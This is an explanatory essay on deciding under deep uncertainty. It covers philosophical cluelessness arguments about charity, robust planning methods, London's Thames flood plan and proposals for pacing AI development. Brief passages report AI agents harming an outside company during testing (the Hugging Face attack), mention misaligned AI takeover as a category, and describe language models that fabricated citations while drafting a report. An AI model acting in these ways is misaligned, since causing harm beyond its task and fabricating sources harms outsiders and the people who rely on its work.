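Lenman objected that this relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probabilities when no evidence favours any of them. The rule can give contradictory probabilities. Suppose you know only that a friend will take a book from a shelf. You could give "red" a probability of one half, because the book is either red or not, or one tenth, because you can think of ten colours. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted rule fails, but argues that people can't do without some version of it. They use one when they give heads and tails equal odds on a coin they know nothing about, and statisticians use one when they begin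 analysing a medical trial without favouring any result. Greaves's reply is convincing in the road example, because the two stories differ only in the act that begins them.

### When they do not cancel

In what Greaves calls complex cases, there are some specific reasons to expect good long-run effects and others to expect bad ones, but no clear way to weigh them against each other. Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives out insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators rank it highly because the nets prevent children from dying. But saving children also affects the size of the population, because they may later have children and because parents may have fewer children when more survive. Even if the population grows, there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad. Foreign money might also weaken the pressure on governments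 to provide health care themselves.

These arguments are not symmetrical, so symmetry no longer justifies setting p at 50%. With M at 10,000, the expected value is 201 if p is 51% and −199 if p is 49%. This difference of two percentage points in p, which no evidence supports, outweighs the foreseeable benefit.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails. The distinction is certainly not sharp. Helping someone across a road might inspire a passer-by to be kind, or it might hold up an ambulance, and neither possibility has an obvious counterpart if the helper walks on instead.

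Greaves is unsure how serious the problem is. People who choose a job, have a child or give up caffeine also have reasons on both sides that they can't weigh exactly. Most of them accept that the choice will be partly arbitrary, and she thinks something would be wrong with a person who was paralysed by every such decision. Either donors should be equally relaxed, or their unease has some other source.

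### A wish or a bednet

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) argues that someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bednets, to Make-A-Wish, which grants wishes to critically ill children. Few people would call Make-A-Wish cost-effective, as its average wish costs about $7,500. In 2018, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation saved a young child's life for about $4,500, so the money spent on one wish could save about 1.7 children.

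The argument combines imprecise probabilities, which represent a person's uncertainty as a set of probability functions, with a rule for choosing between acts. Under this rule, she should prefer one act to another only if it has the higher expected value under every function in the set. If neither act does, she may choose either.

Mogensen cites Bostrom's estimate that cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives, if all that counts is the total well-being of everyone who will ever live. At that rate, a change in risk of one in 10¹⁶ is worth one life. Suppose a donor's evidence can't rule out that spending $7,500 on bednets, rather than on granting a wish, would raise or lower the risk of extinction by up to one in 10¹⁵. That change could add or subtract up to ten lives from the bednets' direct advantage of 1.7 lives,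 so their overall advantage could be anywhere between −8.3 and +11.7 lives. Because that range includes zero, it is permissible for her to fund the wish.

If the donor could limit the possible harm to one life, the whole range would be above zero and she should buy the bednets. The conclusion therefore depends on how wide the range is. Mogensen admits that he can't prove a rational person's range must be wide enough, and he relies largely on intuition here. He also treats the rule as plausible without claiming that it is correct, and acknowledges Elga's objection that it lets people decline two bets that together guarantee a profit.

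Donors can't avoid the problem of an unforeseeable future simply by giving to projects that aim to prevent extinction. Mogensen says there is no good evidence that such projects work.

### The argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni bases a broader argument on outcomes that people have not thought of, or have imagined only vaguely. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, summarises it in three premises:

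- To prefer one act to another for the good of everyone affected, a person must have grounds to expect that an ideal reasoner would give it a higher expected value.
- If her picture of the consequences is too coarse, she has no grounds to expect that either act would come out ahead, or that they would come out equal.
- For any two acts, people's picture of the total consequences is in fact that coarse.

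It follows that nobody has an impartial altruistic justification for preferring any act to any other.

The last premise needs the most support. DiGiovanni argues that a category such as "misaligned AIs take over" covers too many different worlds for anyone to give it a definite value. He also points out that people in the effective altruism movement, who try to use evidence to do the most good, have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of what helps. They will probably discover more. An older example is Iceland's choice between coal and hydropower in 1904, when nobody had thought of a major consideration.

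Unimagined benefits and harms cancel for the old woman at the road, but DiGiovanni argues that this symmetry doesn't hold for the long-run future, because each discovery gives people evidence about what else they may have missed. A commenter objected that this is good news, because people could then correct their estimates in the direction of the discovery. DiGiovanni answered that the evidence points in several directions, and that being unable to combine it is different from having none. This distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that the evidence can never favour one side.

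DiGiovanni also has to explain why the argument doesn't apply to ordinary decisions, since nobody lists every consequence of changing jobs. He says two acts are incomparable only when comparing them depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Someone changing jobs often knows how workplaces operate and has seen similar moves succeed, but nobody has comparable knowledge of, say, civilisations that have settled other stars. DiGiovanni (2025) had already argued in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that people's intuitions don't account for unknown factors precisely enough to make such comparisons.

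*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* objects that even if a question is hard, people may still be able to reach a reasonable judgement on it by investigating carefully. This is a good reason to keep investigating, but DiGiovanni's position is less extreme than the objection suggests. In a comment on his summary, he says that people are "probably" clueless about every pair of acts at present, and that much better evidence and models could plausibly change this for some pairs.

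### Best guesses

The simplest reply is to choose a probability anyway. Gregory Lewis's essay *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023) begins with the same comparison between bednets and wishes. Its title suggests a different explanation for the donor's unease, which is that her estimate is fragile and could easily change with a little more evidence or thought. She should be ready to revise a fragile estimate, but she can still act on it. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, Lewis says that people make better decisions with precise numbers than with imprecise ones. He adds that forecasters have done better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, which gives some reason to trust similar guesses about which acts do good.

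That record offers limited support, because skill on one question doesn't guarantee skill on another. In the study of 25-year forecasts, specialists showed clear skill on nuclear weapons but little on borders. No forecaster has ever had feedback on an act's total consequences. DiGiovanni adds that guesses about those consequences may reflect which possibilities people happen to find interesting.

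Still, a donor who follows her best guess complies with Mogensen's rule, which permits her to fund either charity. She and Mogensen disagree about whether she can say that someone who funds the other charity has made a mistake. If she set p at 51% in the formula above, she would say so confidently, even though another careful person could set it at 49%.

### Leaving out what nobody can assess

A donor could instead ignore the effects she can't assess and decide based on the rest. She would then buy bednets, because she knows that they save children. But her decision can depend on how she groups the effects.

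Suppose a dam would save one worker's life but also divert a flood from one of two villages to the other. Nobody knows which village the flood would hit without the dam, or has any idea of the odds. The flood would kill 10 people without the dam and 12 with it, so for each village, the dam would either save 10 people or kill 12. An engineer who considers each village separately can't tell whether the dam would help or harm it. If she leaves both villages out of her decision for that reason, she will build the dam to save the worker. If she considers the villages together, she knows that the flood would kill two more people with the dam, so building it would lead to one more death overall, even after counting the worker it saves.

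The sensible grouping is obvious here but may not be when effects are spread over centuries. DiGiovanni rejects the approach for this reason, though he accepts that someone who adopts it should arguably favour causes with near-term benefits. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* proposes starting with the reasons for and against particular acts rather than an estimate of everyone's total welfare. This is closer to how people decide, but they still have to judge which remote effects are well enough supported to count as reasons.

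### Reasons that do not depend on total consequences

Even if all these replies fail, people keep many of their reasons to act. DiGiovanni stresses that his argument does not undermine honesty, compassion and other moral norms. A doctor can treat the patient in front of her because he is ill and she has promised to care for him, without estimating how treating him will affect the world a thousand years from now. The bandit also had a strong reason to spare the woman, whoever her descendants were.

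These reasons are less useful to someone who wants to benefit people far in the future. A duty not to lie doesn't help her decide whether to spend money on vaccines or on asteroid detection. Concern for future people may give her a reason to protect them, but she still has to predict what would protect them.

A consequentialist can also deny that cluelessness counts against the theory. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, argues that it should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about knowledge should trouble someone who believes in a world outside the mind. One act may really be better than another even if nobody can tell which. This argument may successfully defend the theory, but it doesn't help anyone choose between acts.

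### How long an effect has to last

Some effects that people intend can disappear. The philosopher Christian Tarsney built a model for the case in which someone tries to put the world into a better lasting state, such as one in which humanity survives. The effect persists until an unrelated event cancels it. For example, people might prevent a pandemic that would have wiped out humanity, only for an asteroid to do so later. If such events occur at a constant yearly rate r, the probability that the effect still exists after t years is

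e^(−rt),

and it lasts 1/r years on average. At a rate of 0.1% a year, about 37% of effects survive 1,000 years.

Suppose a donor can either save one life for certain or fund a project with a one-in-a-million chance of bringing about a state that saves 1,000 lives a year while it lasts. The project saves 0.001/r lives on average.

| Cancelling rate per year | Effects surviving 1,000 years | Average duration | Expected lives saved by the project |
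|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005% | 100 years | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 1,000 years | 1 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 10,000 years | 10 |

The two options are equally valuable when the rate is 0.1%. At 1%, the certain life is worth ten times as much as the project, and at 0.01%, the project is worth ten times as much as the certain life. In another version of the model, civilisation spreads through space and the yearly benefit grows with the cube of time, so a tenfold fall in the rate makes the project 10,000 times as valuable.

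Nobody has a good way to measure the yearly rate of events that would cancel a project's effects. At 0.1% a year, we would expect about five in the 5,000 years of written history, and it is not clear what would count as one. Averaging over possible rates favours the project. If 1% and 0.01% are equally likely, the effects have an expected duration of 5,050 years, nearly all of it from the lower rate. Tarsney warned that the case for giving priority to the far future may rest on very small probabilities of enormous benefits.

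The model addresses the worry that good effects fade, but not Mogensen's or DiGiovanni's arguments, because it assumes that the donor knows which state is better and which project promotes it. If the project is just as likely to cause an equally large and lasting harm, its expected value is zero at every cancelling rate, and a low rate also makes the effects of mistakes last longer.

### Steering towards a world that nobody can foresee

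Bostrom similarly objected to Vinge in 1998 that if people could know nothing about the world after superintelligence arrived, they would have no reason to steer the transition.

An unforeseeable future would remove the reasons that come from the later world, but people would keep their other reasons. If they knew nothing about what came afterwards, then for every story in which an act led to a good outcome, there would be an equally plausible one in which it led to a bad outcome. By Greaves's reasoning, the later world would then not affect which act was better. People would still have reason to prevent deaths during the transition.

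Being able to predict part of the future can restore a planner's reason to try to influence it, but only if she can predict enough to tell whether her action would do good. Suppose a precaution would raise the chance that humanity survives the transition by one percentage point, and that extinction is worth 0. If she can predict that a world with survivors would be worth between 20 and 100, the precaution is worth between 0.2 and 1, so she has a reason to take it even though she knows very little about that world. But if some of those worlds would contain terrible suffering, and the range is −50 to 100, the precaution is worth between −0.5 and 1. She can still predict that it would make survival more likely, but she doesn't know whether that is good.

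A little knowledge about the future can make a planner's decision harder. If she knows nothing about the later world, she can ignore it. But once she learns that a precaution would also give more power to a government that might use it well or badly, she has reasons for and against it and no agreed way to weigh them.

If Bostrom's track hypothesis is right, and the first superintelligence's values determine what follows, a planner would need to know which values lead to better worlds and whether anything she does makes those values more likely, but she would not need to describe the later world in detail.

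## Planning methods that do not rest on a single forecast

Planners seldom have to judge an act's total consequences for all time, where worries about cluelessness are strongest. More often they choose among a few plans, using measures that people broadly agree on, such as cost and lives saved, but they don't know which future will occur. They can forecast the most likely future and pick the plan that suits it best, or they can compare how each plan would do in several futures.

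Suppose a government must prepare for a technology that may arrive early, midway or late in the next 30 years. Under plan A it spends its whole budget now. Under plan B it saves the money until it can buy better equipment. Under plan C it does part of the work now and the rest when arrival looks close. The figures are net benefits on an arbitrary scale.

| Plan | Early | Midway | Late | Worst case | Largest regret | Equal-weight average |
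|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: prepare for early arrival | 80 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 43.3 |
| B: prepare for late arrival | 0 | 50 | 90 | 0 | 80 | 46.7 |
| C: staged | 60 | 55 | 70 | 55 | 20 | 61.7 |

An official sure of an early arrival would choose A, and one sure of a late arrival would choose B. Either official could lose heavily if the forecast was wrong.

### Choosing without a forecast

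Under the worst-case rule, a planner picks the plan whose lowest payoff is highest. Here that is C, whose lowest payoff is 55. Under the regret rule, which Savage proposed in 1951, she calculates how far each plan's payoff falls short of the best payoff in each future. If the technology arrives late, the best payoff is B's 90 and A's is 10, so A's regret is 80. She then picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which is again C. C also has the highest average payoff if she weights the three futures equally.

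Each rule can also lead to a poor choice. Under the worst-case rule, for example, a planner would choose a plan that scored 56 in every future over C, even though it would score 4 points less than C in an early future and 14 less in a late one, and only 1 point more in between.

The regret rule can make the planner's choice depend on a plan she rejects. Suppose someone proposes a gamble, D, that pays −40, 0 and 170. The best possible payoff in a late future is now 170, so C's largest regret rises from 20 to 100, while B's stays at 80. D's largest regret is 120. Under the rule, she should now choose B, although the payoffs of B and C have not changed.

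With equal weights, the answer depends on how she divides up the futures. If she splits early arrival into four futures, one for each country that could get there first, and leaves the payoffs unchanged, four of her six futures are early. A's average is then 61.7 and C's is 60.8.

### The probability at which the choice changes

The planner can instead ask what she would have to believe for another plan to be better. Let p be the probability of an early arrival, and split the rest evenly between midway and late. The average payoffs are

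A: 80p + 25(1 − p)

C: 60p + 62.5(1 − p).

A is ahead when 20p is greater than 37.5(1 − p), or when p is above about 65%. As with the precautions against a South Korean bomb, she only has to judge whether p is above or below that threshold. By the same method, B overtakes C when a late arrival is more than about 62% likely and the remaining probability is evenly split.

The result depends on the even split between midway and late arrival. If the technology is certain to come midway when it doesn't come early, A overtakes C once the probability of early arrival reaches 43%. If it is certain to come late instead, the threshold is 75%. A planner whose estimate lies between those two figures also has to consider how likely the other futures are.

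Defenders of precise probabilities object that people who claim to plan without probabilities are only hiding them. The calculation partly supports this. If the planner wants the highest average payoff and picks C over A, she is acting as if an early arrival is no more than about 65% likely, even if she never thought of a number. But her choice implies only that upper limit, which is a much weaker claim than a precise estimate such as 30%.

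### Testing a plan against many simulated futures

Real plans depend on far more than one arrival date. Planners also face deep uncertainty, where the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems* argues that deep uncertainty strongly limits any method that has to start with all three.

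Robust decision making is a method for planning when the future cannot be forecast. Lempert and Popper trace it to work at RAND in the early 1990s, when they were separately studying problems such as climate change and the move of eastern Europe's communist countries to market economies. Their colleague Steve Bankes was asking how an imperfect computer model could still help people make decisions. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) applied the approach to sustainable development. It proposed that planners ask which present actions would serve their long-term interests, rather than what the distant future will bring.

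The method has five steps:

1. The planner lists the possible plans, the uncertain quantities and the measures of success, and connects them in a computer model.
2. She runs each plan through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain quantities. She does not yet say how likely any of them is.
3. She takes a promising plan and searches the results for the conditions that its failures have in common.
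4. She revises the plan to cope with those conditions and runs it again.
5. When revision stops helping, the people in charge judge whether the remaining dangers are likely enough to justify a more expensive plan.

A small version of plan C shows how the search works. The government begins the second stage when it sees signs that the technology is coming, and the plan fails if the work takes longer than the warning. Suppose the warning and the work could each last from one to ten years. In whole years, there are 100 combinations, and the plan fails in 45 of them. Finishing the design and the permits in advance would take three years off the work and reduce the failures to 21 combinations. The planner can compare that improvement with the cost of doing them early.

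Lempert and Popper call an option robust if it meets the decision-makers' goals reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, whatever future comes. This is close to the regret rule, except that people must decide what counts as reasonable. Planners often make a plan more robust by writing a change of course into it. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a climate policy with a safety valve, which keeps emissions falling without letting the cost rise too far.

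The failure rate depends on which futures the planner simulates, so failure in 45 of 100 combinations does not mean a 45% chance of failure. If she had allowed warnings of up to 20 years, the plan would have failed in 45 of 200 combinations, halving the failure rate with no change in the plan or the world. The simulations are therefore more useful for finding the conditions that would defeat a plan than for estimating how probable those conditions are.

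More computing power doesn't help with outcomes nobody has listed. If the planner never considers that a foreign supplier might refuse to sell an essential part, that refusal will be missing however many futures the planner simulates.

### London's flood defences

Planners can also postpone part of a decision until they know more. In an adaptive pathway, they set out a sequence of possible actions and the conditions for moving from one to the next. A leading example is the Thames Estuary 2100 plan for managing flood risk, which England's Environment Agency published in 2012.

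The Thames Barrier in east London is a row of gates that the Environment Agency closes against storm tides. Walls upstream hold back ordinary high tides. Nobody knows how fast the sea will rise, so the agency ties each upgrade in its plan to a threshold water level rather than a fixed year. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) sets out the thresholds, with heights measured from the standard British reference level. The agency then estimates when the water will reach them.

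| Work | Must be ready before | Deadline in the current plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the walls downstream of the barrier | A flood with a 0.1% yearly chance exceeds 5.24 m at Southend | 2040 |
| Raise the walls upstream | The barrier closes 50 times a year on average | 2050 |
| Upgrade or replace the barrier | A flood with a 0.1% yearly chance exceeds 6.5 m at the barrier | 2070 |

The limit of 50 closures exists because engineers need time between closures to maintain the gates. With higher walls upstream, the agency can let bigger tides through and close the barrier less often, so each upgrade also delays the need for the next.

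Work must be finished by the time a threshold is reached, so a planner needs an earlier signal to start. This signal is called a trigger, an observable condition, fixed in advance, that sets off a planned decision or its review. Suppose a wall has 30 cm of spare height and raising it takes 20 years. If the sea rises by 5 mm a year, the spare height lasts 60 years, and work must begin when 10 cm are left. At 10 mm a year, it lasts 30 years, and work must begin when 20 cm are left. The trigger for raising this wall therefore has to depend on both the height of the water and how fast it is rising.

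The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for the barrier itself, including raising the present one, adding marshland that can store flood water, and building a new barrier downstream. The agency intends to choose by 2040 and wants to hold rights to the land for all seven until then. Four options have very similar costs and benefits. The other three, which have locks and a second set of gates, cost more than present sea-level forecasts justify, although the agency expects to need such a barrier by 2120. Building one now would protect against a wide range of sea levels but would waste a great deal of money.

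The agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. The first full review, described in the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, moved the deadline for the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050 and the decision on the barrier from 2050 to 2040. In 2012 the agency had favoured two of the barrier options, but the review found that the costs and benefits of all the options were much closer together. The agency therefore kept them all open and will reassess them by 2030.

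Since 6 August 2026, the plan's main web page, the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), has included a summary of the latest monitoring review, which covers the plan's first 15 years. That same month, according to The Greenwich Wire (2026), the Financial Times reported that senior agency officials had told ministers the Thames Barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because it is closing more often than they had anticipated. A new barrier could take 30 years to build and would cost at least £20 billion.

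If those figures are right, the work has to start between 2020 and 2030, and a decision in 2040 would come 10 to 20 years too late. Thirty years is plausible, because the present barrier opened 31 years after the 1953 flood that led to it. The report also projects that closures will reach 50 a year by 2035, which is the threshold for raising the upstream walls. That work is expected to be finished by 2050 under the plan. The agency can influence the number of closures, and it already intends to stop using the barrier against smaller river floods. It has said publicly only that it is assessing options for upgrading or replacing the barrier.

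London's planners have an advantage that others may lack, because the sea rises gradually and anyone can count how often the gates close. A pathway protects much less against a change that is sudden or that nobody is measuring, and people who propose triggers for AI policy have to deal with both.

### What it is worth to wait

The agency pays to reserve land for several barriers so that it can choose later. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that option value can justify postponing an irreversible development, even if it looks worthwhile on average.

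The three-plan table gives a rough measure. If the planner could learn the arrival date before committing herself, she would choose A for early, C for midway and B for late, and her average payoff would be

(80 + 55 + 90) ÷ 3 = 75.

That is 13.3 points more than C offers, so she should be willing to give up as many as 13.3 points for the chance to wait and find out. But waiting is valuable only if the information comes while she can still act on it. If she would have nothing ready for an early arrival, and so score zero in that case, the average for waiting falls to 48.3 and she would do better to start on C at once.

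If money earns 3.5% a year after inflation, the government could meet a £20 billion bill due in 30 years by setting aside about £7 billion today. Delaying a large project can therefore save a lot of money, but the work may come too late. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the Thames plan benefits 1.42 million people and £321 billion of residential property.

### Scenarios and short-range questions

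In scenario planning, people write a few detailed and very different accounts of the future and ask how their plans would fare in each. The oil company Shell made the practice famous. Its planners described a sharp rise in oil prices before one occurred in 1973, and their admirers credit the exercise with helping Shell react faster than its rivals.

Scenarios help people consider futures they would otherwise ignore, but vivid details can make a scenario seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability on average, although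 an invasion of Poland was only one of the things that could lead to a break. Tetlock found a related problem in his research for *Expert Political Judgment*. After working through scenarios, experts gave too much probability to too many of them, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%.

Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose combining scenarios with probability forecasts. Planners first write the scenarios, then look for near-term events that would be more likely if a given scenario were unfolding. Forecasters estimate the probabilities of those events and update them over time. Scoblic and Tetlock promise policymakers "regular updates as to which one is likely to emerge" (quoted in Good Judgment, *A Better Crystal Ball*). Good Judgment, which Tetlock co-founded, sells forecasts of this kind. RAND and Metaculus have since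 developed a five-step version, *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, in which subject experts and forecasters concentrate on the influences that are both important and uncertain.

The table shows how one such question could change a plan. Suppose the planner thinks the three arrival times equally likely, and asks whether a certain prototype will work within a year. She puts the chance at 60% if the technology is coming early, 30% if midway and 10% if late. If the prototype works, Bayes' rule gives the three arrival times probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Plan A then averages 61 and plan C 59.5, so she should switch to A, even though 60% is below the 65% line, because little of the remaining probability is on a late arrival. If the prototype fails, the probabilities become 20%, 35% and 45%, and C remains the best plan.

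Learning whether the prototype works would gain her only half a point on average, because it has a one-in-three chance of working and switching would then add 1.5 points. This assumes that she loses nothing by waiting a year for the answer. If she would give nearly the same chance in all three futures for a question, its answer would be worth nothing to her, however accurately forecasters could predict it.

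Forecasters have shown skill on questions that resolve in about the same time as next year's prototype. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the tournament the project won asked mostly about events more than a month and less than a year away. But the planner's 60%, 30% and 10% connect the prototype to an arrival that may be decades off, and the tournament did not test anyone's ability to make that kind of judgement.

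### Whether planners decide better with these methods

Direct evidence is scarce, and most of it concerns what people choose, not how their choices turn out. In an experiment published in 2017 by Min Gong, Robert Lempert and colleagues, people recommended a strategy for managing a fishery, some using scenarios and others using probability forecasts. Those using scenarios more often picked strategies that did well across the range of uncertainty, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst futures. This suggests that scenarios change decisions in the intended direction. The experiment can't show that the decisions were better, because a person who gives up a high average payoff to avoid an improbable disaster may be making a mistake.

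The Good Judgment Project trained forecasters in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development, for less than an hour a year. Collins writes in *Better forecasting* that there is limited evidence that people can learn to overcome their biases, but counts this training as a rare exception. The project measured accuracy on short-range questions, however, not the quality of anyone's plans.

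Shell's success in 1973 is a single case that people remember because it went well. The Thames plan is better documented, since the agency wrote down its thresholds in advance and has twice published the evidence needed to check them. When the sea rose faster, the agency moved its deadlines, which would have cost more with a single fixed design. But the plan's results can't be compared with those of a different plan for London, and the most expensive decision is still to come.

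## Planning for advanced AI when its course cannot be forecast

Officials preparing for advanced AI want a plan like London's, which ties each action to a condition that anyone can check. In April 2026, RAND published advice by Sarma and colleagues on how to make one. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, and they ask how to prepare for a range of arrival dates without giving a specific one.

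Sarma and colleagues want governments to prepare for an early arrival of AGI the way military officers prepare for a war over Taiwan. Officers plan for that war without first agreeing how likely it is, because it is plausible and would do great damage. Sarma and colleagues also ask for conditional forecasts, like the health agency's separate figures for open and closed schools. Such a forecast could give the expected date of AGI under different levels of investment.

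They then sort policies by how much each depends on timing, and by what should set it off.

| Policy | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise, testing of AI systems, tracking of trends | Now | Useful whenever AGI arrives |
| Support for research, computing infrastructure and training | Continuously | Takes years to build up and suffers from stops and starts |
| Security and safety measures | When a system demonstrates a dangerous capability | A system that can help design a pathogen is a danger before anyone sells it |
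| Help for displaced workers | When jobs, wages or productivity change | Officials can measure these effects, but must have money and programmes ready beforehand |

Some policies make sense only on one view of when AGI will arrive. Strict near-term safety requirements rest on the assumption that AGI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs on the assumption that it is not. Sarma and colleagues ask officials to state such assumptions openly and set triggers for reconsidering them. Their two example triggers are AI systems independently completing software projects that take several weeks, and AI systems automating more than half of AI research.

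Sarma and colleagues prefer measures that do reasonably well in every scenario, the same standard as in robust decision making. They only partly accept the common argument that planners should assume AGI will arrive early because preparing too little would do far more harm than preparing too much. Money spent on testing AI systems is useful even if AGI arrives in 2050. But premature regulation can burden small companies more than large ones, hold back defensive uses of AI, and prevent research whose loss nobody will notice. An official who points to a possible catastrophe can also justify almost any precaution.

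This advice is easiest to follow for measures that few people oppose, such as governments hiring more experts. The bitter disputes are over expensive measures that suit only some scenarios, such as halting the training of new models. To decide on those, an official still needs some idea of how likely those scenarios are.

### Errors in a report drafted by language models

The language models that drafted most of the RAND report at first misattributed quotations and cited papers that did not exist. The researchers checked every reference before publication and are confident that no remaining error materially affects their conclusions.

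Some errors remained. The summary correctly describes the main milestone in AI Impacts' survey as machines outperforming people at every task, but a later chapter describes it as machines doing most professions as well as a typical person, which is the wording of an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. The researchers also repeat Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts, which is based on a misread column of data. In their list of indicators, they rate AI systems well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, although another chapter gives two systems scores of about 70% and 85%.

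This doesn't undermine the advice to prepare for several dates. It matters more for triggers, because an official who confused "most professions" with "every task" might act years too early or too late.

### Acting too early or too late

The countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park commissioned the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed. The report describes an "evidence dilemma": AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks accumulates slowly. In a passage quoted on the blog barnoldlaw (2026), it warns that governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society vulnerable. The law firm Wiggin adds in its summary that hasty action could inhibit innovation. The report recommends no specific policies.

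Suppose a rule requiring safety tests costs 1 unit a year, the harm it is meant to prevent would cost 100 units, and good evidence about the risk is three years away. If the rule would certainly prevent the harm, a government should adopt it now when the chance of harm during those three years is above 3%. If the rule would work only half the time, the threshold is 6%. The government therefore needs to estimate both how likely the harm is and how well the rule would work.

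Waiting may improve the first estimate but does little for the second, because people learn whether a rule works mainly by trying it. A government can ease the dilemma by starting with a small measure that expires unless legislators renew it. If the measure proves useless, it will have done little harm, and the government will have learned that it doesn't work. This approach works less well for measures that have to be large to have any effect, such as an international halt to training.

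### Resilience without a probability of disaster

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no one has a usable estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In a 2024 essay, they considered whether such an estimate could be based on the frequency of similar past events, a well-tested theory or personal judgement. They argued that no similar events or suitable theory exist, and that personal judgements vary enormously and have no track record on events of this kind. They concluded that these probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy.

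In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, since companies need time to reorganise and people are cautious about using new systems where mistakes are dangerous. Genewein and colleagues summarise this view as saying that AI's effects are no larger than those of the internet or smartphones. But Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI with electricity, so they do not use "normal" to mean minor.

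They recommend resilience, meaning the ability to limit harm and recover from it. Better email filters, for instance, protect people from fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. They also favour incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers, partly because everyone would then depend on those few, and a single failure could spread everywhere.

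Much of this agrees with RAND's advice, and it has the advantage of not needing a date for AGI. But a government still has to judge probabilities. Like the planner who chose the staged plan, a government that relies on resilience alone is making an implicit estimate, in this case that unrecoverable harm is very unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is, because they expect people to test a system in less important roles before giving it much power. The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence against relying on that sequence, because the agents harmed an outside company while they were still being tested.

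Resilience can also appeal to people who expect AI to be far from normal. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, another RAND publication, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to become better able to withstand shocks, prepare for rivals' military use of AI, and keep as many options open as possible, rather than concentrate on winning the race to AGI or restrict its pace.

### Slowing development to gain time

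Others argue that AI is developing too quickly for society to become resilient in time. An open letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, called for slower development. In his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

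The argument for slowing AI development can be made without forecasting when AGI will arrive. If safety research and legislation take a certain number of years, slower development means that the systems people must deal with during those years will be less powerful. The argument holds only if people use the extra time well and competitors slow down too.

On 30 November Amodei published a second part. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he wants American law to require risk assessments before each training run and tests by government agencies or licensed independent bodies. A regulator could ban the release of a dangerous model, and evaluators would have the same access as employees. A fuller Chinese version, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, describes limits on how fast AI systems may improve their successors. For about 60 to 90 days, a company could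 not use a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Amodei compares such delays to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

Suppose each new model takes four months to build, can do tasks twice as long as its predecessor could, and is essential for building the next. If engineers had to wait 60 days before using each new model, the cycle would stretch from four months to six, and the length of tasks models can do would grow fourfold in a year instead of eightfold. The effect would be smaller if engineers could make good progress with the older model while they waited.

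OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal the same day. They want to limit how much more intelligent than people an AI system may become. Companies could raise the limit in steps by proving their safeguards. Altman and Brockman warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one that shared human values, if it was "vastly beyond our understanding". According to UA.News, OpenAI suggested measuring a model's intelligence by perplexity, which reflects how well it predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that companies calculate perplexity differently, so outsiders could not easily compare their results. OpenAI left open what role governments would have and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

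Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, name competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to voluntary agreement. Competitors that agree to slow down may also break laws against cartels, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Amodei's answer is legislation that binds everyone. But according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article from 2 December, there were still no new laws eleven weeks after his first essay.

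### The case against restraint

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to protect themselves from smaller rivals. He wrote that the proposed requirements "are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that the plan would not work at all for the many small, custom models that businesses use.

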